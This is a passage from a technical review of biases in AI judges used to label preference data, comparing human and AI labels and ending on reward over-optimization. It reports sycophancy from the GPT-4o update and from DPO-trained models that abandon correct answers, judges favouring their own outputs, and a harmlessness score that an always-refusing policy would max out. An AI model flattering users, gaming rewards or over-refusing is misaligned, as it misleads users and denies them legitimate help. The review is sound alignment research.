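Random flips move the longer response's win rate towards 50% but never change which response is ahead, so a reward model learns the right order with smaller margins. The length rule raises that win rate, so a longer response that people would choose 47% of the time now beats the shorter one. The length rule still produces fewer wrong labels. If people would choose the longer response half the time, random flips make 10% of labels wrong and the length rule only 5%, because people would have chosen the longer response anyway in half of the cases the rule decides.

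More data makes a consistent labeling error worse because the pattern stands out more clearly from chance. If an AI labeler prefers the longer of two equally good responses 55% of the time, the longer one wins about 55 of 100 comparisons, which could be chance. Over 10,000 comparisons it wins about 5,500, and chance would rarely move the count more than 100 away from 5,000.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 55% win rate for long responses over equally good short ones means that length adds $\log(0.55/0.45)$, or 0.20, to the reward. In DPO's target policy with $\beta = 0.1$, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ multiplies the odds of a long response by 7.4. If half of the reference policy's answers were long, 88% of the new policy's would be. With LLM-jp-4's $\beta$ of 0.5, the share would be 60%.

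Checking the judge once against human labels doesn't rule out systematic bias. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* that errors which cancel in one set of pairs can stop cancelling in another. Suppose a judge overrates long answers by 10 points on chat prompts and underrates them by 10 points on code. On an even mix, it seems to have no length bias. If the developer's filters then keep four chat pairs for every code pair, the net error is 6 points in favor of length. Margin filters can easily shift the mix this way because they remove far more pairs from some kinds of prompt than from others.

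Adding a few human labels doesn't remove the bias either, as Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*. If people labelled a tenth of the pairs in the example, the longer of two equally good responses would still win 54.5% of the time. The human labels are more useful for estimating the bias and subtracting it.

Most research on particular biases tests only a judge's verdicts. Few researchers have trained a policy on the labels, which is necessary to show that the bias passes into the policy.

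### Length

Length bias is a judge's tendency to favor the longer response even when it is no better. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measures it by starting from pairs that people have labelled and editing one irrelevant property at a time. If the quality stays the same, any change in the verdict must come from the edit. Counting how often a judge picks the longer response doesn't measure length bias, because longer answers are often more complete.

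In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges on 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The right verdict was always a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

| Judge | Preference for longer answers | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
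| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, a score's standard error can be as high as 0.14, so Claude's apparent preference for short answers may be due to chance. The scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large to be due to chance. If a developer split the ties evenly, 72% of Llama's labels would favor the longer answer, compared with 55% in the calculation above.

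Length bias can therefore no longer be assumed in every judge, though these five models date from 2024 and 2025. All five still favoured longer answers when the length was useful: when Soumik cut an answer short, they preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases.

Soumik trained no models on these verdicts, so the calculation above shows the likely direction of the effect but not its size. The simplest remedy is to run a similar test on padded answers before choosing a judge. A filter on length ratios, like LLM-jp-4's, limits how much longer the chosen response can be, but the longer response could still win every remaining pair. A developer can check for this by comparing how often the longer response wins under AI labels and under human labels on the same pairs.

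### Style over substance

Style bias is a preference for how a response looks or sounds over what it says. For the last column of the table, Soumik gave judges the same content both as plain prose and as markdown with headings, bullet points and bold text. Style produced the largest bias in every judge except Llama, whose preference for longer answers was slightly stronger. The judges showed almost no position bias (at most 0.04), but in that test they compared two identical answers and could call a tie.

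Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it might be justified. Soumik therefore had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. The other four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

An AI judge can penalise a bad tone more than a factual error. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) altered one model's answers to Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts with an AI judge. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered the model's score by 13%. Having GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone without changing the facts lowered it by 96%, and compressing the answers lowered it by 63%. The comparison isn't quite even, because a sarcastic tone affects every sentence and a false fact may affect only one. The judge was also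 GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Still, a judge that barely penalises a major error will often label the wrong response as preferred.

Feuer and colleagues also had judges rate style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness separately. Across the models they compared, style ratings correlated with the overall verdict at 0.999, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. This is weaker evidence, since a judge's overall preference for an answer may raise its style rating.

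They then measured how DPO on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, affected three fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B. The table shows scores before and after DPO. The first three score columns are from benchmarks with known answers, and the last is from a GPT-4 judge on Arena-Hard-Auto.

| Fine-tuning data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
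| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

The judge's scores rose much more than most of the other scores, and world knowledge fell every time. Feuer and colleagues report that the Magpie model outscored a version of GPT-4 even though its answers were wordy, didactic and blandly polite. We would expect this if the policy had learned the labeller's stylistic preferences. But Feuer and colleagues did not train a matching model on human labels, so DPO itself could have caused the loss of knowledge. Anthropic had already seen small models lose some ability after training on human preferences.

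Soumik compared nine ways of reducing bias. The best combined a rubric with step-by-step reasoning, ran the prompt with the responses in both orders, and recorded a tie when the two verdicts disagreed. On 400 pairs, this raised agreement with human labels by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reached 71%. Some of the gain may come from the extra ties, because a tie counted as correct when the human label was also a tie. A more direct remedy for markdown bias is to show the judge both responses as plain text and keep the originals in the preference pair.

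### Preference for the labeller's own text

Many experiments have found that models choose their own responses more often than other judges do. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests that a judge in effect treats text it would have been likely to write as better, which would also favor models closely related to the judge. The size and even the direction of this bias vary. In *UDA* (2025), models' ratings of their own Arena-Hard answers ranged from 38% below to 90% above other judges' ratings.

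A strong model may choose its own answers because they are better. To allow for this, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) takes the score a judge gives each of its own responses and subtracts a "gold" judgment of the same response. But the gold judgments come from other AI models, which could share the judge's biases.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using math, code and factual questions with known answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The better a judge was at answering questions, the more often it chose its own answers, and the more often those choices were correct. On MATH-500 pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, the largest Qwen2.5 model was right 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of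 the time.

The two figures are compatible. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 90 of 100 such pairs and always votes for its own answer. Then 90% of its votes are correct, but it also votes for its own answer in all ten pairs where that answer is wrong.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that even the 86% doesn't establish favoritism. A judge tends to answer wrongly when a question is hard for it, and it may then be unable to recognize the right answer, whichever model wrote the wrong one. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge favors itself, it should give its own wrong answer a higher probability than it gives the replacement.

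The table shows some of their results. The last column is the judge's extra preference for its own wrong answer over another model's.

| Judge | Task | Probability given to its own wrong answer | Excess over another model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH-500 | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Factual questions | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
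| Gemma 2 27B | Factual questions | 43.2% | +0.9 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. The size of the reduction varied widely. On MATH-500 it averaged 98.8%, partly because some judges' self-preference fell below zero, while Qwen2.5-72B kept an excess of 20 points, measured on only 20 questions. Larger models were more likely to keep a clear preference for themselves. The control may also remove some real bias, because if the replacement comes from a related model, the judge may favor it for the same reason that it favors its own.

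Chen et al. and Roytburg et al. agree that much of what looked like self-preference has another explanation and that some real bias remains in large models. They disagree on whether reasoning before the verdict helps. Chen et al. found that it reduced votes for the judge's own wrong answers, and long reasoning reduced them further. With the control in place, Roytburg et al. found that reasoning helped in some cases but increased the bias of Qwen models. The judges were all older models, so the size of the bias in current ones is uncertain.

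A judge model may mislabel a preference pair because it can't tell which response is better or because it favors its own responses, and the remedies differ. The first problem calls for giving the judge a reference answer or replacing it with a stronger model. A judge that favors its own responses should not label pairs that include them, although GPT-4 did so for UltraFeedback. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* recommends reserving one model family for judging, but warns that models from different families train on much of the same text. When both responses come from the policy being trained, the judge can't favor one because of which model wrote it, but it may still prefer the one closer to its own style.

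### Preference leakage

A model trained on another model's output picks up some of that model's habits, so a judge related to the original model may overrate the trained one. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this problem and measured it by training student models on different models' output.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers. The three original models (the teachers) judged the fine-tuned copies (the students) against each other. The leakage score measures how much two teachers favor their own students. Each student's score is its win rate with its own teacher as judge, minus the average of its win rates with the two teachers, divided by that average. If a student wins 60% of comparisons with its own teacher as judge and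 40% with the other, the average is 50% and the score is $(60 - 50)/50$, or 20%. The final figure is the mean of the two students' scores.

The score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama. If two students are evenly matched, a score of 23.6% means that each wins about 62% of comparisons when its own teacher is the judge and 38% when the other teacher is. A low score doesn't prove that two judges are unbiased, because judges with the same preferences would also produce a low score.

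The leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell as the link between teacher and judge weakened. It was 8.9% when the teacher and judge were different models from the same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo respectively, and 2.8% with an older series from the same company. Leakage also rose in proportion to the share of training data that came from the related model, with no safe threshold.

In one experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on human-written text, then had GPT-4o and Gemini label the same kind of response pairs and trained a student with DPO on each set of labels. The leakage score was 5.2%, equivalent to a split of about 53% to 47% between evenly matched students. This is direct evidence that a labeller's preferences can pass into a policy through labels alone, though much more weakly than through imitation. The evidence comes from one student model and one pair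 of labellers, and the score was 7.7% on one benchmark and 2.7% on the other.

Telling a judge to be fair is unlikely to help, because the judges did no better than chance when asked to recognise their own students' answers. A small classifier trained for the task identified which of the three students wrote an answer 82% of the time. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove particular cues. For GPT-4o and Gemini's successor, leakage fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the rewriting removed the original style, to 9.8% when it removed the formatting, and to 11.2% when it changed the wording. Much of the leakage is therefore a bias toward one particular style.

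They also tested remedies with GPT-4 as the judge, using human-labelled pairs that included answers from GPT-4's students. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favored its students than it wrongly favored their opponents. This gap was 17.8 points without a remedy, 18.3 with a warning in the prompt and 15.6 with step-by-step reasoning. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples cut it to 7.3.

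A developer can avoid most of the problem by using separate model families to write the fine-tuning data, label the pairs and evaluate the result. LLM-jp-4's developers used gpt-oss-120b for both writing and labelling. Feuer and colleagues' DPO test used GPT-4 for both labelling and evaluation, so some of the rise in the judge's scores may be leakage.

### Errors on hard questions

A judge can also prefer a wrong answer because it doesn't recognize the error. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* to measure this. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept those it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. This gave 350 pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, all from the same model, so differences in style revealed little about which response was correct. Many strong models, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than guessing. Reward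 models scored 59% to 64%, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025).

Judges have improved since then but are still less reliable on hard cases. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) compares judges' ratings of how well a model used software tools with a program's ratings. On easy tasks, the six main judges matched the program 85% to 92% of the time without seeing the correct solution. On hard tasks, they matched it 69% to 79% of the time. GPT-5, the best of them, scored 73% or 79% on the hard tasks, depending on which model had done them. In *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026), models that judge answers about images mostly scored 50% to 70% on pairs of responses with similar reasoning. They did worse when the same model had written both responses, as is usual in on-policy data.

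Written reasoning can make a wrong answer more convincing. The same models consistently preferred a flawed but well-organised argument to a short, direct answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen3-8B judged answers from DeepSeek-V3.1, with and without the reasoning behind them. The paper's figures imply that about 36% of the answers were right. Qwen accepted 63.8% of them without seeing the reasoning and 93.6% after seeing it. It may be better to show a small judge like this one only the final answer.

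Giving judges a reference answer helps far more. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, judge 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, using the verified solutions. The judges classified 96.5% of the answers correctly on average, and more reasoning made no difference. This figure may be slightly too high because the researchers accepted the judges' own verdict as the truth whenever at least 90% of the judging setups agreed, which happened for 553 of the 600 answers.

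Judges with similar accuracy still made different kinds of mistakes. One kind was accepting a wrong answer. Switching the model changed its share of all errors by up to 56 percentage points, and a more detailed prompt lowered it by 29 points. A judge's leniency cancels out in a comparison if it applies equally to both responses, but not when a developer sorts responses into right and wrong or requires a minimum score, as LLM-jp-4's developers did.

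Many prompts have no reference answer. For these, Chen and colleagues' results suggest choosing a judge that can do the task itself, because accuracy at answering and accuracy at judging rose together, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. None of these experiments trained a policy on the mistaken labels, so we don't know to what extent a policy would learn the judge's errors.

### Voting among several judges

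AI judges often make the same mistakes, so a majority vote removes fewer errors than it would if their mistakes were independent. With independent mistakes, three judges that are each right 80% of the time would reach a correct majority 89.6% of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared 92 wrong verdicts by one judge on health questions with three language models' verdicts on the same cases. The models repeated 55.8% of the wrong verdicts, about twice the 27.5% expected from independent errors.

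Combining the three models' verdicts never beat the most accurate single judge on any full dataset, and on one dataset it was 12.8 points worse. The researchers picked the best judge after seeing the results, which a developer labelling new pairs can't do, so combining verdicts may still protect against choosing a bad judge. It can't remove a preference that all the judges share, such as the preference for markdown in four of Soumik's five judges.

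## Human and AI labels compared

People make labelling errors too, and the biases of AI judges would matter less if people labelled no better. The most direct test is to train two policies that differ only in who labelled the pairs, as Google researchers did in 2023. Their models are now very old, but few later experiments isolate the effect of the labels as well.

### Google's experiment

Lee and colleagues compared human labels with PaLM 2 Large's labels for the same pairs. They used 92,000 pairs of summaries and more than 40,000 pairs each for helpful and harmless dialogue. For each task, they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each reward model to train a policy. They built all the reward models and policies from PaLM 2 Extra-Small.

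For summaries and helpful dialogue, human raters ranked responses from the finished SFT, RLHF and RLAIF policies without ties. For harmless dialogue, they marked each response as harmless or harmful, because many responses were equally safe and hard to rank. Three people rated each of about 2,000 sets of responses.

| Result | As rated | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: RLAIF beats SFT | 71% | 59% |
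| Summaries: RLHF beats SFT | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: RLAIF beats RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Helpfulness: RLAIF beats SFT | 63% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: RLHF beats SFT | 64% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: RLAIF beats RLHF | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless responses: SFT | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless responses: RLHF | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless responses: RLAIF | 88% | 91% |

The raters showed no statistically significant preference between RLAIF and RLHF on summaries or helpfulness. RLAIF's 12-point lead in harmless rate is significant, but this measure doesn't penalise needless refusals, so a policy that refused every request would score 100%.

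The length correction matters most for summaries. The SFT model's summaries averaged 132 characters, RLHF's 161 and RLAIF's 164. Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the raters' choice from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, then used its prediction for summaries of equal length. The correction removes more than half of RLHF's and RLAIF's leads over SFT. It barely changes the comparison between human and AI labels, because RLHF and RLAIF lengthened the summaries by about the same amount.

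The researchers also read the summaries. The RLHF policy sometimes invented details, such as an age of 20 for someone whose post gave no age, and the RLAIF policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences. Raters scored 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence, and the two policies' scores did not differ significantly.

### Less accurate reward models, equally good policies

The reward models trained on AI labels agreed with held-out human labels less often than those trained on human labels did: 74.2% against 79.3% of the time for summaries, 67.8% against 76.0% for helpfulness, and 69.7% against 72.1% for harmlessness. Yet the two kinds of reward model produced equally good policies for summaries and helpfulness, and the one trained on AI labels produced the safer policy for harmlessness.

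Errors in the held-out labels don't explain this. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and each annotator finds it with probability $a$, independently of the others. Two annotators then agree with probability

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2.$$

This agreement is an estimated 73% to 77% on the summary data. At 75%, $a$ is about 85%, so a perfect reward model would match only about 85% of the labels. On the same assumptions, a reward model that matches 79.3% of the labels is right 91% of the time, and one that matches 74.2% is right 84% of the time. Random errors in the test labels therefore make the gap between the two models look smaller than it is.

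A better explanation is that the test favors the reward model trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues point out that this model's training and test labels come from the same source. The model can score well by learning those annotators' particular preferences, which the raters who judged the policies may not have shared. The test also uses responses that other models wrote earlier, whereas during reinforcement learning the reward model must score new responses from the policy.

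In the same experiments, a reward model's accuracy on held-out labels only loosely predicted how raters judged the policy trained with it. A reward model trained on labels from a short prompt matched 77.9% of held-out labels, and one trained on labels from a detailed prompt with reasoning matched 74.2%. Yet raters preferred the policy trained with the second model, and that policy still won 55% of comparisons after the length correction.

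In the other case, PaLM 2 Extra-Small supplied the labels, and the reward model matched only 66.4% of the human labels. The policy trained with that reward model still beat SFT 68% of the time. After the length correction it won 59%, the same as the policy trained on labels from PaLM 2 Large. Much of the small labeller's error was probably random, because it often chose a summary by its position, and such errors mostly average out. The SFT summaries may also have had obvious faults that even a rough reward model could correct. Better labels might matter more for a policy that is already good.

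### How much comes from a stronger labeller

An AI labeller may help mainly because it is a much stronger model than the one that wrote the SFT data. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, argue that this difference explains virtually all of the gain in many open models of the time. Developers had fine-tuned these models on answers from GPT-3.5, then trained them on preferences from GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues asked what would happen if GPT-4 wrote the fine-tuning answers instead of GPT-3.5.

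They took about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and trained several base models in three ways:

- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts.
- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on pairs for the other 90%, labelled by GPT-4.
- SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

GPT-4 then judged each trained model's answers to 805 AlpacaEval questions against those of an older OpenAI model. DPO on GPT-4's preferences after SFT on GPT-3.5's answers raised the win rate by more than 10 points, except for Llama 7B, which gained much less. But SFT alone on GPT-4's answers did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 both wrote the SFT answers and labelled the pairs, DPO added little or nothing. The results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

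They also tried PPO on Mistral 7B, with little compute. PPO gained at most 3.4 points over SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, compared with 14.4 for DPO, and still did worse than SFT on GPT-4's answers.

To explain this, Sharma and colleagues simulated a choice among 100 responses ranked by quality. The student's responses cluster around the 40th percentile and the teacher's around the 80th. Feedback on its own responses improves the student, but this feedback can't reinforce good responses that are missing from the data. The student reaches better responses directly by imitating the teacher.

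The base model also limited how much feedback could help. Mistral 7B won 71.1% of comparisons after DPO on its own preference data and 68.5% after DPO on Llama 7B's. Llama 7B won only 45.0% with its own data and 47.6% with Mistral's.

However, the evaluation probably favors imitation. Sharma and colleagues expected DPO to benefit from having the same model label the pairs and judge the results. But in later experiments on preference leakage, judges overrated student models that had imitated them far more than those trained with DPO on their labels. GPT-4 may therefore have overrated the models that had learned to write like it. The test with Claude has the same problem.

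The pairs were also unusual in that each contained one response from the teacher and one from the SFT model, chosen because this worked better than using two from the SFT model. When GPT-4 was the teacher, it was comparing its own answer with a much smaller model's, so its label probably added little information beyond which model wrote each response. The lack of improvement in that case is weak evidence about how useful a judge is when the responses are close in quality.

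AI feedback can also help when the labeller is no stronger than the model being trained. When Lee and colleagues used direct RLAIF for helpfulness, the policy started as an exact copy of the judge, and raters preferred the trained policy's responses to the original's 66% of the time. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) reports that labels from a task-specific model with 125 million parameters matched or beat human labels for training students roughly 10 to 100 times its size.

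Imitation also needs a teacher better than the student, and the developer of a leading model may not have one. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on preference data from weaker models. SFT on the chosen responses lowered the model's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5. In another test, SFT on the model's own responses lowered the average to 62.7, while DPO that favored those responses over responses from a 3-billion-parameter model raised it to 64.3.

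These gains are small, but preference training can produce larger ones. In *Olmo 3*, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's score rose after DPO from 66.2% to 70.7% on a 2025 mathematics competition and from 75.8% to 81.9% on a coding benchmark, but fell from 83.9% to 80.6% on a test of following precise instructions.

The method is less reliable with other models. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), average changes across benchmarks ranged from a loss of 0.14 points to a gain of 0.82. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using Olmo 3's preference data on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. At first, DPO left the model less accurate than it had been after SFT. DPO helped only after the two mechanisms that spread tokens evenly among the parts were turned off.

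Most of these delta learning pairs were labelled by a rule based on model size, so they are stronger evidence for training on contrasts than for using AI judges. When a much stronger model is available, it still makes sense to follow Sharma and colleagues' advice to try SFT on that model's answers first, and to count only the improvement beyond that as a benefit of the labels.

Their experiments included no human labels, and they caution against applying the result to RLHF. People find it easier to compare answers than to write them, so their comparisons can teach a model more than their own answers. But a strong language model can usually write a good answer, and comparing two answers may even take it more computation than writing one, because it has to read both.

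### What disagreement between people means

Estimates of how well AI labels match human ones depend on how well people agree with each other. Lee and colleagues used Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical, to measure agreement among the people who ranked their policies' responses, and got 0.6 to 0.7. With three raters, this means an average correlation of only 0.40 to 0.55 between two people's rankings.

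Some of this disagreement comes from the labeling format. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that human preference datasets rarely let annotators say that neither response is better. If two responses are equally good, annotators who have to pick one will disagree at random, even if none of them makes a mistake.

People also disagree because they want different things. Suppose 60 of 100 users find a joke acceptable and prefer it to a plain answer, while 40 find it offensive. Every label may be accurate, but two users chosen at random would agree only 52% of the time. By the same calculation as for length bias, DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of telling the joke by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. A policy that told the joke half the time before training would then tell it 98% of the time, even though 40% of users find it offensive.

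An AI labeller doesn't solve this problem, and if it returns a hard label, it hides the disagreement before training starts. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) argues that when users need to agree with a model's decisions, such as what counts as toxic, developers should train and evaluate it on those users' preferences. The paper also proposes ways to separate careless labels from real disagreement. This matters because removing every annotator who disagrees with the majority would raise agreement but make the data less representative.

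### Confidence, length and flattery

Human labels have consistent biases too. The length correction in Google's experiment suggests that raters favored longer summaries, although longer summaries may also have covered more of the post. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) that people noticed fewer factual errors in more assertive-sounding text. Anthropic researchers reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views, and sometimes chose a convincing wrong answer that agreed with the user over a correct one.

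Human raters' tastes can affect a product used by millions of people. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, it explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Offline evaluations and tests with a small group of users had looked good, though some expert testers had thought the model's behavior seemed slightly off. OpenAI had made several changes at once, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

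Users' choices are also hard to check. *Users as Annotators* (2025) studies ChatGPT's comparison mode, which sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better. A company can test paid annotators with questions whose answers it knows, or ask them the same question twice. It can't do either when users write the prompts. The paper proposes drawing the two responses from different models, so that a user's pattern of choices gives some evidence of how carefully they choose. But this wouldn't remove from the data a preference for flattery that careful users share.

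AI-built preference data can also make a model sycophantic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. It uses 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every tested model had answered correctly, and 11 objections of varying force. Olmo 3 7B abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

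The pairs that follow the model-size rule caused most of the increase. Training on them alone gave a rate of 35%, while training on the pairs judged by GPT-4.1 produced less than half the original increase. In the rule-based pairs, the chosen responses came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B. Qwen3-32B gave in to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses cut the trained model's rate to 0.6%.

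As with best-of-N pairs, the reward that best fits the labels is the log-ratio of a response's probabilities under the two sources. Training therefore rewards anything that Qwen3-32B does more often than Qwen3-0.6B. Blank and colleagues approximate the reward for giving in by the log-ratio of the rates at which the two models give in, which is $\log 22.5$, or 3.1. Across 15 policies trained on different model pairs, this log-ratio explained 76% of the variation in sycophancy.

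Checking the labels one by one would not have revealed the problem. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn. The user corrected a fact in just 11 conversations, and the chosen response did not wrongly give in in any of them. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect because the signal was spread across the whole dataset.

Blank and colleagues also tested Tülu 3 8B, whose preference pairs contained responses from many models, judged by GPT-4o. The model's sycophancy fell slightly during its original DPO training, but more than doubled from the SFT level when they replaced those responses with ones from the two Qwen models. Which models write the responses can therefore matter as much as who labels them.

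### Are human labels noisy and AI labels biased?

A common rule of thumb is that AI labels are less noisy than human labels but more biased. *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data, offers some support for the claim about noise. Its human labellers agreed with each other on nearly 80% of 300 pairs, and its AI labellers on more than 90%. Agreement between the human and AI labellers reached 90.3%.

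An AI labeller can agree with people more often than they agree with each other if it makes fewer random errors. Under the simple model used above for summaries, if two people agree 80% of the time, each is right about 89% of the time, so a perfect labeller would agree with either of them that often. By this estimate, the best AI labeller in TaP agreed with people about as often as a perfect labeller would. But many of the choices may have been easy, because the two responses in each pair came from different models.

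Agreement between AI labellers is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between people, because the models often make the same errors. AI labels have little noise only if the developer has the model compare each pair of responses in both orders and averages the results.

How biased human labels are depends on what the developer wants to measure. A representative sample of people's choices is, by definition, an unbiased measure of which responses people will choose, but people's taste for confidence and flattery makes it a biased measure of which answers are accurate and useful. AI labellers can have human preferences more strongly than people do, as Soumik found with markdown.

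The number of labels also affects which kind of error matters more. Suppose people are about evenly split between two kinds of answer, and a developer wants to estimate the exact split. With $n$ independent human labels, the standard error is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. An AI labeller with no noise and a bias of 5 points is always 5 points off, which is the typical error of 100 human labels. With 10,000 human labels, the typical error falls to half a point, but adding AI labels doesn't reduce the 5-point error. The rule of thumb is therefore most useful for large datasets, provided the people's own biases are acceptable.

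### Evidence by task

For general chat, AI labels are often good enough to replace human ones. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) compares two models trained on pairs where automatic scores and human annotators disagreed. The model trained on the scores' choices performed better than the one trained on the annotators' choices. Using only disputed pairs makes the difference between the labels much easier to see than in a full dataset, where most labels are the same. Lambert writes that academic studies find AI preference data comparable to human data, but the leading labs still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

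The case for AI labels looks strongest in safety, where Google's RLAIF policy clearly beat its RLHF policy. A model can apply one written standard consistently to thousands of harmful prompts. But people still have to choose the standard, and the joke example shows why a majority vote may be a poor way to choose it.

There is less evidence on expert subjects. Lee and colleagues recommend treating trained human experts' judgments as the gold standard in fields such as medicine and law, but their experiments didn't test this, and models were far weaker when they wrote it. Since AI judges do much better when they have a verified solution, experts may be more useful writing reference answers than choosing between responses.

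Evidence on languages other than English is also limited. TaP's high agreement rates come from work on Chinese, which has plenty of training text. LLM-jp-4's developers used an AI judge to label their Japanese preference data but did not compare its labels with human ones. For a language with little training text, a developer should check a sample of AI labels against native speakers' choices before relying on the rest.

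## What happens when selection is strong or repeated

A scorer trained on preference labels is imperfect, whether the labels come from people or from an AI model. As a developer draws more candidates, the highest-scoring response is more likely to be one whose score is too high. Beyond some point, further selection makes the chosen responses worse even as their scores keep rising. This is called over-optimization.

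### Two kinds of scoring error

If a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same spread, then on average half of any lead over the mean score is error. When quality has a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 16 responses scores on average 2.5 above the mean, but its quality is only 1.25 above the mean. Selecting with a perfect scorer would raise quality by 1.77. Drawing more responses still improves the expected quality of the one selected.

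With rare, large errors, by contrast, more draws can eventually lower quality. Suppose one response in 1,000 is worthless but gets the top score because of a flaw in the reward model. The chance of selecting such a response is 1.6% with 16 draws, 6.2% with 64 and 40% with 512. Quality eventually falls because this chance at first grows almost in proportion to the number of draws, while the gain from selecting among ordinary responses grows more and more slowly.

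*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses a similar case to prove a limit on best-of-N. If each draw has a probability of at least 3/N of producing an overrated response, that response appears among N draws more than 95% of the time. In the worst case, best-of-N therefore falls short of the ideal policy by an amount that grows with the reward model's error multiplied by $\sqrt{N}$.

### The curve for best-of-N

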